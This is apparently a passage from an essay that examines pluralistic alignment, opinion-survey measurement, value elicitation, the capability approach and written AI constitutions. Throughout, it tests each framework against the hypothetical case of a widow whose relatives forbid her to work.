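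Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly defined window leads to false balance, and they allow developers to add restrictions, such as safety requirements. A developer would presumably exclude advice to beat a disobedient widow, but it is harder to say whether to keep advice that she obey to avoid a beating. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a way to train one small model to give several perspectives, where an earlier system needed separate models of different communities and another to combine their answers. Overton pluralism can therefore be built with fewer models, but someone still has to decide which perspectives to include.

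*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) places both cultural alignment and personalisation under steerable pluralism, but the two can conflict. A model that answered Metha Bai from her community's perspective would probably tell her to obey, and one that answered from her own perspective would tell her to work. Sorensen and colleagues recognise that broad categories can hide differences among the people in them, and suggest considering several attributes together. "A widow of this caste who wants a job" fits Metha Bai better than "Rajasthani" does, but if designers keep adding attributes, each category will eventually contain only one person.

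Steering also favours the user. If a relative asks how to persuade Metha Bai to stay indoors, a model that faithfully adopts his perspective will help him, and she has no part in the conversation. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) distinguishes those on whose behalf a system acts, such as users and companies, from others it affects. LaCroix thinks we should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what drawbacks. By that test, a model could serve the relative perfectly and still be badly aligned for Metha Bai.

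A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer with the same probability as a member of the chosen population would. If 80 percent of villagers favour the custom, the model will recommend obedience in about four conversations out of five, so the advice a widow gets will depend on chance. This counts against using such a model as an adviser, but advising is not its main purpose. Sorensen and colleagues recommend it for tasks like testing a survey before giving it to real people, and say it is unsuitable when a model's behaviour needs tight control. They also ask whose views a general chatbot would copy, but don't claim to know.

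These methods all require someone to choose a population or set limits, but they also share a deeper commitment to accepting competing views. Sorensen and colleagues defend pluralism partly because many modern societies value this acceptance. Metha Bai's relatives may think that there is one right view of a widow's duties and that nobody should introduce her to other views. A pluralist model can report what they think, but it can't do what they want because that would mean leaving out Metha Bai's view.

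### Measuring the distance between models and countries

Researchers can measure how closely a model matches a country's opinions by comparing its answers to survey questions with those of people who live there. *Reflections and New Directions* names OpinionsQA and GlobalOpinionsQA as two widely used sets of questions. Comparing only averages can mislead. Suppose a survey asks people to rate, from 1 to 5, how far they agree that men should have first claim on scarce jobs. If half the respondents choose 1, half choose 5, and a model always chooses 3, the averages are identical even though no respondent chose 3.

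Sorensen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing whole distributions. One measure they mention, the Wasserstein distance, is the average distance answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In this example it is 2, because every respondent's answer is two points from the model's. A model that chose 1 half the time and 5 half the time would have a distance of 0.

Sorensen and colleagues cite studies from 2022 and 2023 in which models' perspectives often skewed male, white, American, liberal and wealthy. They also present evidence, some of it from their own experiments, that standard alignment training may make a model's answers less representative of a population's answers. The models in those studies are several generations old. Laukkonen and colleagues report a finding, which they associate with work from 2025, that state-of-the-art models are far more homogeneous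 than human populations. This homogeneity would matter even if the models' views were good, because people in very different places would get much the same advice.

Comparing a model's views with a country's also assumes that the model's views are stable. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested this assumption with nine leading models. Each model played an agent that had to make a decision, such as whether to stop a chemical leak before the lawyers had reviewed the case. The study used three scenarios, each with five paraphrases and five levels of stakes, and ran every combination 100 times where both choices were defensible. With the stakes held constant, rewording a scenario shifted how often a model chose an action by up to 99 percentage points. None of the nine models behaved coherently across all three scenarios.

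The 99-point shift is the largest in the study, not a typical one, and a decision under time pressure is different from a survey question. The study also doesn't compare the models with any country. But it gives good reason to distrust a cultural score based on one wording. A researcher studying how a model answers questions about widows and work should word each question in many ways and report how much the answers vary.

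Besides the effect of rewording, Libert and colleagues measured whether a model's choices swung back and forth as the stakes rose, whether it decided identical cases the same way, and whether it rejected an option that everyone involved considered worse than a permitted alternative. They say researchers can measure all of this without adopting a particular moral theory. For rewording, this is plausible when two versions differ by a comma or the name of a software tool, but less so in the widow's case. A critic would say that "her family asks her to honour her late husband" describes the same situation as "her relatives forbid her to work" but leaves out the threat, while the relatives might say that the second description leaves out the honour. To decide whether one paraphrases the other, a researcher has to know which features matter morally, and the two sides disagree about that.

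Even a reliable measurement of how a model's answers differ from those of a country's respondents would not show that the model ought to be closer to them. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, argues that calling a model biased always presupposes a standard. A model might differ from Egyptian respondents because it gives women an equal claim to scarce jobs, and someone who calls that a defect has to explain why the model should agree with the majority. Neuman is just as critical of assuming that a model is unbiased if it always talks about rights and tolerance. Its answers may express one historical morality, perhaps the professional norms of universities and technology companies, and calling them unbiased would make that morality the standard for judging all others.

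Neuman also explores the more hopeful hypothesis that a language model might reach impartiality by combining many people's standpoints into a "view from everywhere". Rawls instead sought impartiality by having people ignore who they were. A model has no sex, class or nationality of its own, but it has learned from the words of many kinds of people. Neuman accepts that it might still reproduce the outlook of the institutions that produce the most text. In the widow's case, for example, women who are not allowed to leave the house have probably written far less of the text that models learn from than people with opinions about them have.

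### Restricting what counts as a value

Some researchers would specify what form a value must take and leave its content to the people who hold it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) laid the groundwork for this approach in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* by criticising the assumption that an AI system should satisfy preferences. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, that some values can't be measured on a single scale, and that rational choice theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. Metha Bai's relatives, for instance, could rank honour above her safety and still have consistent preferences.

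Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align each system with standards that suit its social role and are negotiated by all the relevant stakeholders. A narrow role largely determines those standards. For example, a legal-aid service should tell a widow what the law allows, and a temple's information service should explain what the custom requires. A general-purpose assistant has no narrow role, so its designers need an ideal of what a good assistant does. Metha Bai and her relatives both have a stake in that ideal. If everyone has to agree, the relatives can veto any standard that would help her. Counting only reasonable objections would prevent this only if someone judged the relatives' objections unreasonable.

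Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, apply similar ideas to institutions as well as machines. They describe how values get lost as they pass up through an organisation. For example, a user wants meaningful connection, the social media platform counts daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue. A record of preferences can't prevent this loss because it contains the choice but not the reason for it. They propose replacing such records with "thick models of value".

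The proposal for thick models of value uses "thick" in a different sense from a thick account of human nature. The term is borrowed from thick concepts and thick description, and it refers to representations that include what a value means to people, why they hold it and how it relates to their other values. The proposal compares such a model to a grammar, which determines what counts as a sentence but not what anybody should say. A thick account of human nature makes claims about what matters in a human life. "A widow's first duty is to her husband's family" and "a widow should be free to earn her living" could both be well-formed values in a thick model, but an account like Nussbaum's can't endorse both.

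Edelman and colleagues group the possible restrictions under four headings:

- **Subject or format.** A value might have to be part of living well, and not merely a means to something else.
- **Practice.** A norm might have to be one that a community accepts, or a value one that somebody formed by grappling with a moral situation.
- **Fitness.** A value might have to be beneficial from many standpoints, or a norm might have to be one that people can justify to each other.
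- **Improvement.** A new value might have to correct an error or omission in an old one.

These restrictions give different results for the custom. It easily passes a test of community acceptance, since the village accepts it. It would have trouble with a test of mutual justification, because the relatives would have to justify it to Metha Bai. Edelman and colleagues say the restriction on format would exclude acquiring wealth, because wealth is only a means. Metha Bai's wish for a wage might fail for the same reason, while her relatives' concern for honour, which they value for its own sake, would pass. An interviewer could fix this by asking her what the wage is for, and she might say that she wants to feed her children by her own work. But the choice of test isn't purely about form, because it still affects whose values are considered.

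Form and content are also hard to separate. Edelman and colleagues' example of restricting the subject of values is an account of AI assistance that defines well-being by capabilities. That account uses Nussbaum's list of capabilities, which makes it thick in both senses.

The most developed example is a method called Moral Graph Elicitation. Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues had a language model interview Americans about difficult requests, including how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. When people began with a verdict, such as telling her not to do it because the Bible forbids it, the interviewer asked what they would pay attention to when choosing a reply. On reflection, some mentioned whether the girl could consult trusted mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by moving from one value to another,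 and the researchers combined these judgements in a graph to find the values the group considered wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 percent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value was not judged the wisest.

The result is encouraging because abortion divides Americans bitterly, yet the method found considerations that opponents could both respect. But people who accept a result as fair may still think it mistaken, and the sample came from one country, where people are used to arguing with neighbours who disagree. If the interviewer asked about the widow Metha Bai, a relative who began with "she must stay in" might say he attends to her safety and the family's good name. She might attend to whether her children will eat. The villagers would then judge which value is wiser. If most of them thought that a widow grows wiser by giving up her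 independence, the graph would record that judgment.

Edelman and colleagues want their models to distinguish moral progress, such as the rejection of slavery, from mere change. To exclude the village's verdict on widows in the same way, a designer would have to say that a norm must be justifiable to each person it binds. Without that commitment, the approach can't offer Metha Bai any protection. The commitment is a good one, but the relatives don't believe they owe a widow a justification.

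### Aiming at capabilities

Designers could instead state openly what people are entitled to. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) turns the capability approach into a formal model of when an AI system benefits somebody. The model also covers people who never use the system, so it can represent Metha Bai even when a relative is typing.

| Symbol | Meaning | Metha Bai's case |
|---|---|---|
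| x | Resources, including information | Her small plot of land, and what she knows about jobs |
| c | Personal characteristics | She is able to work. |
| s | Social conditions, including norms | Her relatives enforce the custom. |
| b = f(x; s, c) | What she does and is if she uses her resources in way f | At home and hungry, or earning and beaten |
| Q | Every b she could achieve | Both of these |
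| Q* | The members of Q that reach a minimum level of every basic capability | Neither of these |

The basic capabilities are Nussbaum's ten, and the minimum level of them depends on a person's characteristics but not on her society. Metha Bai's relatives therefore can't lower the minimum by pointing to the custom, which counts as one of the things that restrict her. They might instead claim that women have different characteristics. But London and Heidari allow for differences to cover people with disabilities so severe that they could never reach the usual level, whereas Metha Bai could reach it if her relatives left her alone.

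London and Heidari set two necessary conditions for any action that affects a person:

1. It must not empty her Q*.
2. For each life that is among the best open to her by her own values, it must leave her one at least as good.

Metha Bai's Q* is empty before she asks the chatbot anything, and in such cases they say the minimal duty is not to make matters worse. Advising her to ignore the custom and get a job might make them worse, since she would face a beating. An assistant would give her meaningful help if it found work she could do safely, or an organisation that would protect her. The model therefore leaves open whether she should obey the custom. Under it, she is entitled to an acceptable option but currently has none.

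Like Nussbaum's list, this also covers the second widow, because her Q* doesn't depend on what she wants. London and Heidari's model is less informative about how she came to accept the custom, because it treats her considered values as fixed. They leave changes in those values to later work.

The second condition causes trouble when applied to the relatives. The best life by their values may include an obedient widow at home. If an assistant helps Metha Bai to leave, it takes that life away from them and may leave nothing they consider equally good, so the condition as written would forbid the help. London and Heidari avoid this result in their prose by saying that a person may pursue any reasonable life plan that doesn't impinge on other people's basic entitlements. The formula needs this limit but doesn't include it.

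The relatives might say that they confine her for her own good. London and Heidari think such interference is sometimes justified. In their example, a man absorbed in conversation boards the wrong train, and a friend who knows where he means to go drags him off. They require that the friend know what the man would choose by his own values, that the man be unaware of some relevant fact, that there be no chance to inform him, and that the force be proportionate. The relatives meet none of these conditions. The conditions also limit what an assistant may do to the second widow. It can nearly always inform her, so it will hardly ever be justified in steering her without her knowledge.

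London and Heidari base their account on an interest they think everyone shares in being able to form, pursue and revise a life plan. They don't claim to derive it from biology. The account leaves the choice of plan open, but it can't give up the idea that people may revise their plans without losing its reason for the ten minimums. A family that thinks a widow's life was settled by her marriage rejects that idea.

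Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, apply the capability approach to AI tools, especially in medicine. Their practical advice concerns conversion factors, the conditions that let a person turn a resource into something she can do. For instance, a law may keep every child at school until eighteen but achieve little where neighbours disapprove of educating girls. Similarly, an assistant that lists job vacancies would be useless to a widow whose family won't let her leave the house, however well it performed in a laboratory.

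Ratti and Graves think people may add to Nussbaum's list of central capabilities, but on their interpretation nobody can remove one without violating human dignity. An auditor who applied this view would fault any tool that helped keep widows from seeking work, even though the widows' relatives would want to take the ability to seek work off the list.

### Flourishing without a single ideal

Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, think AI developers have focused too much on preventing harm, and want systems that also support flourishing. They describe four families of theory, which identify a good life with pleasure, with getting what one wants, with a list of objective goods, or with the excellent use of human capacities. They do not choose one, and propose that a system should represent several ideas of the good and reason about the trade-offs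 between them.

An AI system needs guidance when ideas of flourishing conflict. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest starting from values that recur in many cultures, such as safety, relationships, agency, making sense of one's life and taking part in a moral community. They admit that not everyone accepts even these and that people interpret them differently. They also say that developers should anchor systems to values that embrace liberty and pluralism, or at least don't preclude them. For example, a custom that relatives enforce on a widow by beatings clearly precludes her liberty, so a system anchored this way should not recommend it as one way of flourishing among others.

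Some proposals try to avoid paternalism by letting "individual users and communities" decide what a system should pursue. A person who asks an assistant to hold her to her long-term goals has consented to its guidance, whereas a company that chooses the goals for her is imposing them. This distinction is sound, but it doesn't settle what to do when the user and the community want different things. If the village sets up an assistant to uphold its customs, Metha Bai will get guidance that others consented to. If each user decides, she can ask for help finding work, and her relatives can ask for help keeping her at home. Only the anchor resolves this conflict, by putting her liberty before their tradition.

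The choice of measurements raises the same difficulty. Laukkonen and colleagues would like to follow users for years to see whether an assistant helps them grow or makes them dependent. In the meantime, they suggest short-term signs, including changes in a person's sense of autonomy, competence and connection to others. An assistant that helped the second widow take pride in keeping the custom might raise her sense of competence and connection. But the measurements could not show whether it had also reduced her autonomy or had helped her live by values of her own, because they would already depend on an answer to that question.

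The proposal states explicitly that some political and cultural traditions put collective stability or authority first. It can give people in those traditions a good deal of room, but it can't let them take away other people's freedom to disagree.

### Values that developers write down

Developers can also write out the values they want a system to follow. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic uses, the principles come from sources such as human rights law and codes of ethics. The model uses these principles to criticise and revise its own answers and is then trained on the revised answers, which replaces much of the rating by people. OpenAI publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec. Laukkonen and colleagues describe such specifications as a contract between developers, users and regulators that combines broad objectives, more detailed rules and strategies for resolving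 conflicts.

Edelman and colleagues classify both as "values-as-text" and think text alone is a poor basis for moral reasoning. They imagine a student who asks an assistant for the answers to a take-home exam. An assistant instructed to be helpful could supply the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain only the ideas. The instruction leaves the widow's question open too, since a helpful assistant might explain how to find work, how to live peacefully with her family, or both.

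They also warn that each correction to a text can have unforeseen effects. For example, a developer might add "but be safe" after an accident. For Metha Bai, staying indoors tomorrow morning is safest, so an assistant that followed the new words might advise her to obey for as long as the threat lasts.

This criticism is strongest against a short list of slogans. A specification that ranks its rules and explains how to settle conflicts has some of the structure that Edelman and colleagues ask for, and they exempt law from their complaint because it has precedents and procedures for interpretation. Writing values down also has an advantage over learning them from raters, because nobody outside the company can inspect the raters' reasons. Metha Bai's defenders could object to a specific sentence in a published document, but they would still need to check how the model behaves, since Libert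 and colleagues found that rewording a situation can reverse what a model does.

A developer can't avoid the moral choice by writing rules only against harm. Laukkonen and colleagues observe that a system may refuse to help with a bomb but help someone run a factory farm more efficiently, which reflects a view about whose suffering counts. A rule of even-handedness doesn't avoid the choice either. In 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI published work on how fairly their models treat opposing political views. A developer applying such a standard to the widow's question has to decide whether the custom is a controversy with two sides or a violation of somebody's rights. A constitution that draws on human rights law tends to support the second answer, and so relies on the equality that the relatives deny.

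Public input could make such a document less a reflection of one company's opinions. In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, the principles come from public deliberation, and developers can revise them as people's views change. Edelman and colleagues complain that the process produces statements like "The AI should be fun", which are hard to apply. A more serious difficulty is that someone has to choose which people to consult. A panel from one country would set rules for users in others, and one that represented every country in proportion to its population would include many people who approve of customs like the one in Metha Bai's village.

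A developer could prevent the panel from overriding some principles, such as equal rights for women. It would then be claiming authority to overrule the people it had consulted. Any developer that uses a panel has to claim some authority of this kind, because even one that always followed the panel would have decided that the panel should rule. Metha Bai has no reason to object to a company that uses its authority to protect her, but she has no vote if it later changes its mind.

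LaCroix concludes that alignment needs continuing institutions where people affected by an AI system can contest its objectives. Such institutions would help Metha Bai more than a well-meaning document does, provided she could use them. If the developer held a meeting in her village, she would need her relatives' permission to leave the house, and they could attend too. An online consultation might reach her if she had a phone and could answer in private.
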